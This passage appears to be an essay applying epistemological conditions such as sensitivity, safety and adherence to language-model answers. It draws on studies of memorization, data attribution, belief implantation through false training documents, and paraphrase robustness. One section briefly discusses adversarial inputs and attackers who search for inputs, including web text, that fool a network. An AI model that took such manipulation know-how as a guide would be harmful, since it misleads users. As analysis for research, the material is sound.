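A fact that appears in many documents scores near zero for each of them. Suppose that k documents give the date of the fire, and that a network answers "1874" whenever it has trained on at least one of them and never otherwise. If k is 2, removing one document changes nothing, so Feldman's score is 0 for both. The quarter-sized samples soften this effect without removing it. A model that lacks one particular document still answers correctly unless its sample also lacks the other k − 1, which has a probability of 0.75^(k−1). The score of each document is therefore

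1 − (1 − 0.75^(k−1)) = 0.75^(k−1).

The value is 1 when a single document contains the date, 0.75 when two do, and about 0.075 when ten do. Yet if someone removed all ten, no network would give the date.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern among about 38,000 news pages that had near-duplicates, where the correlation between a page's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. They intended this, because they wanted to exclude common knowledge such as the fact that Paris is in France. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that two examples that resemble each other but nothing else in the data will not get a high Feldman score, even if the network has memorized both. On that view, the score really measures whether a network can generalize to an example from the rest of the data.

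Sensitivity depends on the records' joint effect, because if the hall had burned in 1875, every honest record would have been different, not just one.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, measured the joint effect of many training sentences by deleting them. They trained one model on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts for which the text offered some support, such as the capital of Poland. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer above all the other candidates in each of three wordings, which it did for 20.5 percent of the facts, or about 660. They then removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a learned fact, as well as sentences that mentioned only one half if that half was fairly rare, and trained a second model on the remaining text.

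The second model lost 261 facts, about 40 percent of those the first had learned. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 points because the second model also gained facts, which offset much of the loss. With sentences about Warsaw removed, for example, Warsaw no longer competed with Prague as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. The 400 or so answers that survived are harder to interpret. The filter may have missed sentences that used unusual names, and a model can guess from related facts, such as a composer's birthplace from the language of his songs.

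Removing a lot of text can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the facts removed. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controls for this. It removes the relevant facts from some versions of a Persian text collection, and from another version it removes a similar amount of random text while keeping all the evidence for those facts.

### Labels with no connection to the truth

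An answer can depend on its training example as closely as possible and still have nothing to do with the truth. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the classic demonstration in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with one drawn at random, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". They trained standard image networks on these labels without changing the training settings.

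When trained on photographs with random labels, a network called Inception, with about 1.6 million weights, gave the assigned label for 100 percent of them. On new photographs it was right 9.78 percent of the time, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly but scored about 86 percent on new photographs. Training on random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a bigger network fitted 95.2 percent of more than a million random labels spread over 1,000 classes. The networks also fitted labels for images made of random pixels.

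The result surprised researchers because many had assumed that something about the networks or their training would stop them from fitting pure noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) remarks that with random labels "there is nothing to learn". A typical photograph in this experiment should have a memorization score of about 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90, since a network that had not seen the photograph's label would output it one time in ten.

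About one random label in ten is correct by luck. Suppose a photograph of a frog is randomly given the label "frog". The trained network answers "frog" because of that label, and the answer is true. If the animal had been a toad photographed in the same place, the draw would have given the same label, and the network would still have learned to answer "frog". The answer is therefore insensitive, even though it is true and memorized, with a score near 0.9. An answer that depends strongly on a training record is sensitive to a fact only if the record also depends on that fact.

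### Tracing an answer to its sources

Nobody can train a frontier model hundreds of times to find out where one answer came from. Searching the training text takes less computation. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for word-for-word matches to a model's output, so it can miss a source after small changes in wording. In tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables broke the longer matches into short pieces that many documents shared.

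Influence functions instead try to estimate the effect of retraining from a single trained model. The estimate uses gradients, which give the direction in which each weight would have to move for the model to predict a text better. If the gradient for a training sentence points in much the same direction as the gradient for the answer, then training on the sentence probably pushed the model toward the answer. In symbols, the influence of sentence z on answer a is

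g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z),

where the g's are the gradients and H records how sharply the training loss curves as the weights move. H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so each method approximates it in its own way. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied one such method to a model with 8 billion weights and 160 billion tokens of text.

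Influence functions have worked poorly for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues applied them to the facts that their second model had lost, for which retraining had already shown that the removed sentences mattered. Of the ten Wikipedia sentences that one leading method ranked highest for each fact, only 19 percent mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66 percent mentioned just one. Some of the sentences that mentioned one half may have contributed, but many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

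Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found part of the reason that attribution methods miss the documents a model learned a fact from. They taught a model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents were responsible. When each fact had one document, a method called TRAK found it about 90 percent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than a tenth of them. The standard training loss multiplies the gradient for each token by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that token. If the model has learned the crucial token so well that p is 0.99, its gradient shrinks to a hundredth and the rest of the document outweighs it, which makes the source of a well-memorized fact hard to find. Dropping this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document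 raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Plain keyword search often does better than influence methods at finding documents that support an answer. In one comparison in *DATE-LM* (2025), keyword search placed 86 percent of the supporting documents among its first 50 results, compared with 9 percent for an influence method. But keyword search doesn't examine the model, so it would return the same documents for a model that had never trained on them. It finds texts that state an answer, whether or not those texts produced it. *DataDignity* (2026) tests for a related error, mistaking a document on the same topic for a source of the answer, by planting documents that cover the topic but omit the facts needed for the answer.

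### When documents disagree

The town hall answer came from one sentence, but training data often contains contradictory claims. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct and wrong solutions equal probability.

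When the errors were random, the largest of the original models preferred the correct solution in 59 percent of pairs. When every error followed the same false rule, it did so in 48.8 percent, which is close to an even split. Models with up to about 3 billion weights showed the same contrast. When correct and false solutions were not equally common in the training data, the model usually preferred the more common kind. It preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent when 80 percent did.

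A mathematical rule is not much like an isolated date, so findings about the rule apply only tentatively to the town hall's date. Still, ten people who misread the register independently will probably produce several different wrong years, which compete with each other, whereas if nine websites copy one encyclopedia's misreading, the same wrong year appears ten times in the training data.

A network that has seen two versions of a fact may answer with one, such as "1874", while its weights also hold a trace of the other, "1847". In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) gave models two biographies of each of 1,000 invented people, which disagreed on one point, such as the person's university. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate what it would predict if it stopped at any of them. In a model with 48 layers, confidence in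 one answer grew steadily until about layer 40, then fell as confidence in the other rose. Altering the activity of a single late layer switched the answer to the other university in 24 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model.

A network can give an outdated answer even when the fact changed before training. Suppose Ruth Adeyemi became mayor a year before the company gathered its training text, but her predecessor had held office for twenty years and appears in far more documents. The network may have learned both names and still give the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested for this using only facts whose newer version a model could produce when the question included a cue about the date. Without the cue, four models still preferred the outdated version about 4 to 10 percent of the time.

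### How many false documents change an answer

Another way to measure dependence is to count how many contrary documents it takes to change an answer. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights accepted 40 false facts at a rate of 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that acceptance typically began at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents and kept rising with more, and that less plausible claims needed more documents. The studies used different facts and different tests of acceptance, so they don't give a single number of documents needed to change an answer.

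These counts bear more on adherence than on sensitivity. Adding false documents to a model that has already learned from true ones is like a world in which the hall burned in 1874 and hundreds of websites later got the year wrong. If such a world is nearby, adherence requires the network to keep answering "1874" in it. But if the fire had really happened in 1875, the network would never have been trained on the true reports of 1874, and a single sentence might have taught it the other year. An answer that does not change after training on 500 false documents can therefore still be sensitive.

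## Safety: could the network easily have been wrong?

Safety covers every way the network could easily have answered falsely, not only cases where the fire had a different date. The philosopher Ernest Sosa proposed it as a replacement for sensitivity in 1999, and Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard soon defended their own versions. All three hold that knowledge requires safety, but they disagree about which mistakes count, and that largely determines whether a memorized answer counts as safe.

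### Which mistakes count

Sosa's condition, which Piller (2019) quotes alongside sensitivity in *Beware of Safety*, is that if S believed p, p would be true. Sosa requires p to be true in all the nearby worlds where S believes it, because the condition would be useless on the usual reading, under which we would consider only the closest such world. If S does believe p, that is the actual world, so every true belief would be safe, including a lucky guess. Later versions add that S must believe p by the same method.

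In Bertrand Russell's stopped-clock example, a woman glances at a clock that reads noon and believes that it is noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. In a nearby world, she looks a minute sooner and forms the same belief, which is then false, so her actual belief is unsafe.

Pritchard's early version is a little more lenient. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, it requires the belief to be true in all the very close worlds where S forms it in the same way, but only in most of the other nearby ones. Pritchard drew on an analysis of luck. Someone is luckier to survive a sniper's shot that misses by a centimeter than one that misses by a meter, because the world in which the bullet hits is closer.

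Both conditions are forms of single-proposition safety, since they concern only the proposition that the person actually believes. This is a problem for mathematical beliefs. Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, retells Pritchard's story of Mathema, who works out 12 × 13 on a calculator without realizing that it is broken and displays numbers at random. It happens to display 156, the right answer. Since 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, Mathema's belief could not have been false, so it automatically meets both conditions. But the calculator could just as easily have shown 157. Pritchard responded by widening the condition to method-wide safety, which covers every belief that the person forms on the same basis in nearby worlds, whatever its content.

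Williamson widens the safety condition further, to include beliefs in similar propositions on similar bases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. The first card says that oranges are fruits and the second that America is a province of Australia. Pat's belief about oranges is unsafe because the same method easily produces a false belief.

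In Williamson's version of safety, whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows, so he does not offer a method for deciding who knows what. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, sets this version aside because it rules out counterexamples in advance. Anyone who thinks that a person knows will also think that the nearby errors were not similar enough to matter. Using Williamson's version to prove that a network does or does not know a date would be equally circular, though it is still a useful guide to the kinds of error that might count.

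### Why safety is not sensitivity reversed

Sosa's conditional is the contrapositive of the sensitivity condition, "if p were false, S would not believe p". Swapping the two halves of either conditional and negating both gives the other. In mathematics a statement and its contrapositive are equivalent. For example, "if a number is divisible by four, it is even" is equivalent to "if a number is not even, it is not divisible by four".

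A counterfactual can be true while its contrapositive is false, as an example from the philosopher David Lewis shows. Boris stayed away from a party only because Olga was going. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. The contrapositive is that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone. That is false, because only her presence kept him away.

Sensitivity depends on the nearest worlds where p is false, however far away they are, while safety depends only on nearby worlds. The two tests can therefore disagree when p could not easily have been false. In one of Sosa's examples, a man drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He seems to know this. He would have believed it even if the bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief is insensitive. But it is safe, because the chute is in good repair and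 the bag could not easily have snagged.

Alspector-Kelly recounts a similar case that Jonathan Vogel described in 1987. You leave a glass of lemonade with ice in it on the patio for four hours in 95-degree heat (35 °C), and you know that the ice has melted. But if someone had moved the glass to the fridge without telling you, you would still have believed that the ice had melted.

A network that generalizes can be in the same position. Suppose a user describes the glass on the patio and asks whether the ice has melted. No training text mentioned this glass, but the network has learned from many other texts how heat affects ice, and it correctly answers yes. The answer is insensitive, because if a neighbor had put the glass in the fridge, the user would have typed the same question and received the same answer. It still has single-proposition safety, provided that neighbors rarely do such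 things. If the network also gives the right answers about a glass in the freezer and a chocolate bar on the patio, it has method-wide safety for questions of this kind. A memorized answer, by contrast, is supposed to be sensitive but unsafe.

Single-proposition safety can be too easy to satisfy in such cases. Alspector-Kelly points out that when p is true in all nearby worlds, a belief in p is safe whatever its basis, even if it came from an astrologer. If a network answered "yes" to every question about melting, its answer about the glass on the patio would be just as safe as that of a network that had learned something about heat. Only the method-wide condition distinguishes the two, because the first network would also answer "yes" when asked whether the ice in the freezer had melted.

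### When a reworded question gets a different answer

People who call memorized answers unsafe usually have in mind that a small change to the question can make the network change its answer. Spelled out for the town hall, the argument runs as follows:

1. Asked "When did the town hall burn down?", the network answers "1874", which is true.
2. Asked "What year was the fire at the town hall?", the network answers "1847".
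3. The user could easily have typed the second question.
4. The network would have answered it by the same method.
5. So the network could easily have given a false answer by the same method.
6. So its answer "1874" is unsafe.

An experimenter can check the first two premises. The third depends on which inputs count as nearby, which is a large question, but the premise is plausible for a rewording this ordinary.

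A defender of the network could resist the fourth premise by describing the method very narrowly, as answering exactly the string "When did the town hall burn down?". No rewording could then count against the answer. A remark in Grundmann's *Saving safety from counterexamples* (2020) suggests why this is a mistake. Imagine a man who happens to look at a clock during the one minute a day when it is accurate. We could describe his method as "reading this clock during its good minute", which never fails, but nobody intends to rely on a clock in that way. He assumes that the clock works all day, and by that standard it is unreliable. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot a question is relying on it to answer the question, and she has no reason to think that her particular wording is a lucky one.

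So the argument succeeds as far as the fifth step. The sixth follows only if "unsafe" is meant in the method-wide sense. In the single-proposition sense, the answer "1874" is safe if the hall burned in 1874 in all the nearby worlds where the network gives that answer. In the world where the user types the second question, the network answers "1847", so that world doesn't count. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a woman who sees a car coming down the road. She could easily have been looking at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car, but this does not make her actual belief any less safe.

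Vandenburgh's condition for users also concerns a single proposition, because it considers only worlds where the program gives the same output. A flipped answer is a different output, so on this account flips are not evidence of a lack of safety.

The network's answer does fail adherence, Nozick's fourth condition. If the user had reworded the question, the hall would still have burned in 1874, but the network would not have given that date. The answer also fails method-wide safety, because the same method has produced the false answer 1847, just as Mathema's calculator might have shown 157.

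The clerk's possible slip leads to the same verdicts: it threatens adherence and method-wide safety, but not single-proposition safety.

Safety depends on what the network says when it stops giving the right answer. If it had answered the second question with "I don't know", adherence would still have failed, but neither kind of safety would have been affected, because the network would have said nothing false. An experimenter who counts every changed reply as a failure is therefore measuring adherence rather than safety.

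A lookup table is the extreme case, because it answers entirely from memory. It has hardly any adherence, since it returns nothing when the wording changes. But it has method-wide safety as long as its stored answers are correct and could not easily have been wrong. Memorizing an answer is therefore not enough to make it unsafe. The problem with a network is that it nearly always produces an answer, even when it has nothing relevant to draw on.

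Safety is different from high probability, as lotteries show. Before the draw, a woman with one ticket believes that it will lose. She is almost certainly right, but Alspector-Kelly notes that she would have been wrong if the balls had fallen slightly differently, so her belief is unsafe. By the same reasoning, a network could give the right year for 999 of 1,000 wordings and still lack method-wide safety, if the user could easily have typed the remaining one. Williamson allows no errors in nearby worlds, while Pritchard allows a few outside the very closest ones and would presumably excuse an error that only an odd wording causes.

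### When the answer should change and does not

Suppose a network has memorized "7 × 8 = 56" without learning to multiply. Given 7 × 9, it still outputs 56.

An experimenter who looked only for changes in the output would find this network perfectly stable. Its answer to 7 × 8 is trivially sensitive and, like Mathema's belief, trivially has single-proposition safety. If it also gives 56 however the user words the question, it meets the adherence condition. Yet the network plainly has not learned to multiply. Of the four conditions, it fails only method-wide safety, because the same method that gave a true answer about 7 × 8 gives a false one about 7 × 9.

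The output "56" is the same both times, but it expresses a different proposition each time, because the question supplies the rest of the content. The fake-barn case has the same structure. Jones doesn't know that he is in a district full of painted barn fronts. He looks at the one real barn and thinks "that is a barn". The real barn could not easily have failed to be a barn, so his belief has single-proposition safety. But he could easily have looked at a fake and thought the same words, which would then have expressed a different and false proposition. Many philosophers conclude that Jones does not know. If they are right, a network that outputs "56" for every question doesn't know the answer either, even when 56 is correct.

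Someone could object that a mistake about 7 × 9 is irrelevant to whether the network knows 7 × 8. People often know one thing and are wrong about related things, and as Zhao observes, hardly any belief would be safe if every possible error counted. Zhao discusses Sven Bernecker's example of Mia, who walks into a soccer bar and asks a customer how a match ended. He tells her, correctly, that it was a tie. The customers are reliable about who won but often get the scores wrong, and this one could easily have given her a wrong score instead, such as 1–1 when the match had ended 2–2. Mia seems to know that the match was a tie, even though she could easily have got a false belief from him. A network might likewise be reliable about the century of a fire but often wrong about the year, and it would be harsh to deny that it knows the century because of its errors about years.

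A defender of method-wide safety can reply that two propositions are close enough only if they answer the same question. "It was a tie" and "it was 1–1" do not both answer "What was the exact score?", so Mia's belief is safe. This rule would treat the network's two failures differently. The town hall answer would still be unsafe, because "1847" and "1874" answer the same question. But the answer to 7 × 8 would be safe, because "7 × 9 = 56" does not answer "What is 7 × 8?"

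The rule seems too narrow, though. Pat's two cards answer different questions, but that doesn't make Pat's method any better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe the truth that 42 × 17 = 714 or the falsehood that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. If the coin toss leads them to the true belief, they are lucky to be right, even though the false one would have answered a different question. Anyone who accepts these judgments has to count at least some errors about other questions, and 7 × 9 is about as close to 7 × 8 as another question could be.

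Zhao doubts that any principled rule will get every case right. In one case, Roger asks a friend at MI6, the British intelligence service, whether it secretly keeps brains in vats. The friend wrongly thinks it does, but lies and says it does not. Roger's resulting belief is true, but only by luck. In another case, a teacher privately rejects evolution but teaches it from reliable sources because that is her job, and her pupils seem to know what she taught them. In both cases the listener could easily have formed the false belief that the speaker believes what they said. If we count that error, the pupils' belief is unsafe too, but if we ignore it, Roger's belief is safe. This is a serious problem for a general theory of knowledge, but less so for the multiplication case, where the false answer is about the subject matter, not a speaker's beliefs.

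Piller gives a different reason to look beyond the single proposition. We want our beliefs to fit the world, as we want our shoes to fit our feet. Single-proposition safety reverses this, because it holds the belief fixed and depends on whether the world would still fit it. Piller argues that we want to be safe from error, which means being able to get the right answer whatever it turns out to be, and that this requires telling the relevant possibilities apart. A network that cannot distinguish 7 × 8 from 7 × 9 is not safe from error in this sense, even though its belief about 7 × 8 could not have been false.

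### How a sensitive answer can lack single-proposition safety

Neither the flip nor the 7 × 9 case affects single-proposition safety. A sensitive answer can lack this kind of safety in only one way.

An error world is a world where p is false but S believes p by the same method as in the actual world. Single-proposition safety requires that no error world lie within some distance d of the actual world, where d is the limit of what counts as nearby. Sensitivity requires that there be no error world among the closest worlds where p is false and S uses that method. Suppose a true belief is sensitive but lacks single-proposition safety.

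1. Since it lacks single-proposition safety, there is an error world w within distance d.
2. In w, p is false and S uses the method. So the closest worlds of that sort are no further away than w.
3. Since the belief is sensitive, none of those closest worlds is an error world.
4. But w is an error world, so it is not one of the closest. It must lie further out than they do, though still within d.

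The believer must therefore keep the belief in some nearby world where it is false, though not in the nearest such worlds. *Safety, sensitivity and differential support* (Zalabardo, 2017) describes a belief of this kind. You see a vase on a stand. If the vase were missing and the room were at 19 °C or warmer, a hidden projector would project a perfect hologram of it. The room is at 18 °C. In the nearest worlds without the vase, the temperature is still 18 °C and you see an empty stand, so your belief that there is a vase is sensitive. But the room could easily have been a degree warmer, and if the vase had then been missing, the hologram would have fooled you.

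In the town hall example, the clerk could have the same role as the projector. In the closest world where the hall does not burn in 1874, it burns the following January and the clerk writes 1875. But people often write the old year in January. In a slightly more distant world the clerk does this, nobody corrects him, and the network learns "1874" for a fire that happened in 1875. If that world is close enough, the answer is sensitive but lacks single-proposition safety. This error requires both a later fire and a mistake by the clerk, and rewording the question gives no information about either.

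Zalabardo thinks that even this possibility is an artifact of how philosophers read the two conditionals. For safety they check every world out to a certain distance, while for sensitivity they check only the closest worlds in which p is false. Zalabardo finds this difference odd. Consider "if the currency were devalued, interest rates would go up". Whether the government has in fact devalued the currency should not determine whether we test this claim against a range of tax and inflation levels or only against the present ones.

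Suppose we give sensitivity the same margin, d. If the closest worlds where p is false lie at distance c, a sensitive belief must then have no error worlds within c + d. Since c cannot be negative, c + d is at least d, so there are also no error worlds within d. Every sensitive belief therefore has single-proposition safety. Zalabardo suggests that Nozick himself may have understood sensitivity this way. On this reading, the clerk's January slip would make the answer "1874" insensitive as well as unsafe.

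So if "unsafe" has its single-proposition sense, the claim that memorized answers are sensitive but unsafe either cannot be true or is true only when a rather special kind of error is nearby. The claim is much more plausible in the method-wide sense. Zalabardo's proof does not apply to that sense, because an error about 7 × 9, or the answer "1847", is not a false belief in the original proposition.

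### Can someone know without being safe?

A memorized answer that lacks method-wide safety fails to be knowledge only if knowledge requires that kind of safety. Some philosophers think knowledge doesn't require safety at all. One of their main examples is Comesaña's party guest, who nearly came dressed as Michael and would then have gone to the wrong house. In another, from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, a man pours himself a glass of water and correctly judges that it is pure. The person beside him has just won the lottery, and if she had lost, she would have spitefully slipped a tasteless toxin into his glass. He seems to know that his water is pure, although he could easily have been wrong.

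Bogardus replies that both men were in danger before they formed their beliefs but not when they formed them. If poison gas is seeping into your house and you put on your gas mask just in time, you were in danger a moment ago but can now breathe safely. In the same way, once the guest has decided against the costume, he can safely believe the directions he gets.

Mark McBride's chapter *Safety* defends a similar reply but restricts it to cases where the guest made a considered decision not to dress up, so that the worlds where he wears the costume are not close. If he had tossed a coin to decide, those worlds would be close and his belief would be unsafe, and McBride thinks we would be less inclined to say that he knew where the party was.

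This reply would considerably strengthen the case that the network's answer is safe. The clerk could have made a mistake in 1874, but the register, the encyclopedia and the weights are already fixed by the time the user asks her question. Perhaps she nearly typed the other wording, but she has now typed this one. The remaining risk comes from chance in the network's answer. If the network gives "1874" a probability of 0.9 and "1847" a probability of 0.1, it is at risk of error when it answers, much like the guest with the coin. If "1874" has nearly all the probability, that risk is tiny.

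Nearby worlds must be allowed to differ from ours in some ways before the moment of belief. When a shopper sees red shoes under red lights, for example, it matters whether the owner could easily have put out white ones that morning. If nearby worlds had to match ours in every detail until the moment of belief, then, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any true belief about the past would be trivially safe. The date of a fire is a fact about the past, so a defender of the network who held everything fixed up to the user's question would make the answer "1874" safe by definition.

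Bogardus agrees that knowledge can be unsafe but thinks that an example of this works only if the danger is still present. In his example, someone has left a radioactive isotope beside the world's most accurate clock. The isotope may decay at any moment, which would freeze the clock at 8:22. It has not decayed when Smith reads 8:22 on the working clock and correctly believes that it is 8:22. Bogardus says that she knows the time, although she could very easily have been wrong. He compares her method to a bridge that may still have many virtues even though it is in danger of collapse. If he is right, a network's answer could be knowledge even if the network was close to making a mistake at the time.

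Grundmann defends the safety requirement against all these examples by arguing that we should hold the method fixed when judging safety, and that the method may include outside conditions, such as good light or, perhaps, a working clock. Smith's method would then be reading a working clock, so worlds in which the isotope has stopped the clock would no longer count. But Grundmann adds that we need a good reason for each condition we fix. The clock that is right for one minute a day gives us a reason not to fix the wording of a network's question, since reading that clock would count as safe if we fixed the minute at which it is read.

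## Which changes to a question count as small, and how often they change the answer

The argument that the answer "1874" is unsafe relied on the premise that the user could easily have typed a different question. That is plausible if the other question is "What year was the fire at the town hall?" but not if it has half its letters scrambled. If every conceivable input counted, no network's answers would be safe, and neither would anyone's beliefs. So we need a way to tell which changes matter before we count how often they change the answer.

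### When a different input is a nearby world

One option is to measure how much the input itself has changed. For a photograph, this might be the average difference in color between corresponding pixels, and for a question, the number of characters that differ. Any input within a fixed distance of the original would then count as nearby.

Vandenburgh's x-rays show why comparing pixels fails as a way to judge whether a change is small. Pixels don't record how an image was produced, so nearly all of them change when a patient stands slightly to one side, and none change when a hacker plants a copy.

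The number of characters changed doesn't always show how small a change to a question is. Changing "7 × 8" to "7 × 9" replaces one character, while rewording a question can replace nearly all of them, yet a user could easily have typed either version. The text of "Who is the mayor?" is the same in March and in October, even if the mayor resigned in the summer and the correct answer changed.

Vandenburgh thinks a formal measure of distance would be worth having, though we would have to check it against our judgments about particular cases. Another philosopher, Stefan Buijsman, gives such a measure a larger role. According to *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, he holds that a process needs to be reliable only within a local range of circumstances, set by a similarity metric. The range must be wide enough to rule out an accidental connection between input and output.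 A range that contained only 7 × 8 would be too narrow, because a network that always outputs "56" would be perfectly reliable within it.

Vandenburgh suggests counting a possibility as nearby if its probability, given the program's output, is above some threshold. Suppose a program detects Covid well but mistakes SARS for it. In an ordinary hospital, perhaps one in 10,000 of the patients it diagnoses with Covid really has SARS, while during a SARS outbreak perhaps one in ten does. If the threshold is one in 100, the same program's correct diagnoses are safe in the ordinary hospital but unsafe during the outbreak, because a patient who has Covid could then easily have been one with SARS.

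This works quite well for questions, because a company that runs a chatbot can see what its users type. If one user in five asks about the fire using the second wording, that wording counts as nearby no matter how many characters it changes.

But the result depends on how we group the inputs. Suppose users misspell the town hall question in 1,000 different ways, each typed by one user in 10,000. With a threshold of 1 percent, no single misspelling counts as nearby, but misspellings as a group do, because together they make up 10 percent of what users type. Almost any exact string of words is rare, so applying the threshold to single strings would exclude nearly everything. It makes more sense to group inputs by the kind of change, as most experiments do.

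Lotteries are also a problem. A given ticket's chance of winning is below any reasonable threshold, so the belief that it will lose counts as safe, contrary to the usual verdict.

Another of Vandenburgh's examples fits the threshold badly. A program identifies gulls partly by the water behind them. Vandenburgh calls its correct identifications unsafe because it would also label a warbler in front of the same water a gull, and adds that safety can depend on inputs nobody will ever meet in practice. The threshold excludes the warbler case, though, if warblers almost never appear in front of water. Vandenburgh suggests we might consider it anyway because someone could change the bird without changing the background. But someone could also change a single pixel without changing the bird, and Vandenburgh does not want every such change to count.

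We have to decide which changes count as small before looking at the answers. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) judge a model's advice by testing whether a recommendation survives changes that leave the decision the same, then changes that make the situation more specific, and finally changes that broaden it or move it to a related one. They leave open what makes a change "reasonable", much as Sosa and Williamson leave nearness undefined, but they require that this judgment not depend on whether the recommendation survived. Otherwise a defender of the network could dismiss every wording it got wrong as too strange to count.

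### Inputs built to cause mistakes

Researchers can often make a network fail with changes that people barely notice. Vandenburgh mentions a method that changes an image classifier's answer by altering one pixel, as well as pictures that look exactly like a horse but that a network labels "dog". Computer scientists call these inputs adversarial, and many think a trustworthy network should withstand them.

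Vandenburgh argues that safety does not require robustness to adversaries, which people lack too. A zookeeper could fool visitors with a painted mule, and a skilled liar can fool almost anyone, but we can still learn things by looking at zebras and listening to people. Such deception undermines knowledge only where it is likely. Similarly, if someone is likely enough to tamper with a network's inputs, even its correct answers to genuine inputs are unsafe, like the belief of the man who looks at the one real barn among the fakes. A company could therefore make its network's answers safe by keeping attackers away from its inputs, without changing the network.

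Vandenburgh accepts that a stricter standard may be needed where nobody can secure the inputs and the adversaries are sophisticated. Vandenburgh's example is a program that detects automated accounts on social media, where the owners of those accounts have a strong incentive to find posts that fool it.

The case for strictness is stronger than this exception suggests, because attackers do not choose inputs at random. If one input in a billion fools a network, ordinary users will almost never type it, but an attacker who can search for it may find it and use it every time. The risk then depends on how likely it is that someone has the motive and access to attack, not on how rare such inputs are. A person who asks about the town hall has no motive to trick the network into giving the wrong year, but a chatbot that searches the web before it replies also reads text by strangers who might have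 one. How serious a mistake would be may matter too. Grote and colleagues describe a framework in which the seriousness of mistakes determines how much accuracy a network may lose when conditions change, which would favor a stricter standard for a hospital than for a quiz.

### Which changes bear on safety

An x-ray is evidence about the patient, so a different x-ray may mean that the patient is healthy. If the program would still have answered "Covid" in that case, its actual answer lacks single-proposition safety. But the wording of a question is not evidence about when the hall burned, so changes to it can bear only on adherence and method-wide safety, as the switch to "1847" did.

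| Change | Example | Is it nearby? | What a false answer counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewording | "What year was the fire at the town hall?" | Yes | Adherence and method-wide safety |
| Typing error | "When did the twon hall burn down?" | Yes, if there are only a few | Adherence and method-wide safety |
| Engineered perturbation | A string of symbols that an attacker found by search | Only where attacks are likely | Adherence and method-wide safety, if nearby |
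| Answer-changing change | "What is 7 × 9?" instead of "What is 7 × 8?" | Usually | Method-wide safety |

Some questions are like x-rays in that they contain the only evidence the network has. When a user asks about the ice on the patio, the network has to rely on the user's description, which could easily be out of date. This risk applies only to answers that the network works out rather than recalls.

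### How often rewording changes a correct answer

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on four sets of questions. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. GSM8K contains math word problems for schoolchildren, and MATH-500 contains harder math problems. One of the 13 models, GPT-4.1-mini, reworded each question several ways, and automatic checks discarded any version that stayed too close to the original wording or changed the question's meaning. Faghih and colleagues removed randomness from the models' replies, so any difference in a model's answers had to come from the wording.

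For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of correctly answered questions whose most common result across the wordings was no longer a correct answer.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.5 | 13.2 | 6.9 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 32.6 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

A majority is a lenient standard, closer to Pritchard's early version of safety than to Williamson's. If a single failed rewording is enough, as it would be for Williamson, GPT-4.1's rate rises from 11.3 to 33.9 percent on SimpleQA and more than tenfold on GSM8K, from 1.9 to 25.9 percent.

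The stricter figures are less trustworthy, however. When people compared a sample of the GSM8K rewordings with the originals, they agreed that the two asked exactly the same thing in 92.4 percent of cases. There were about eight rewordings per problem. If the faulty ones were spread at random, the share of problems with at least one would be

1 − 0.924⁸ ≈ 0.47.

Nearly half the problems may therefore have included a rewording that asked a different question, and these rewordings could account for many of the 25.9 percent. A few faulty rewordings would rarely change the majority.

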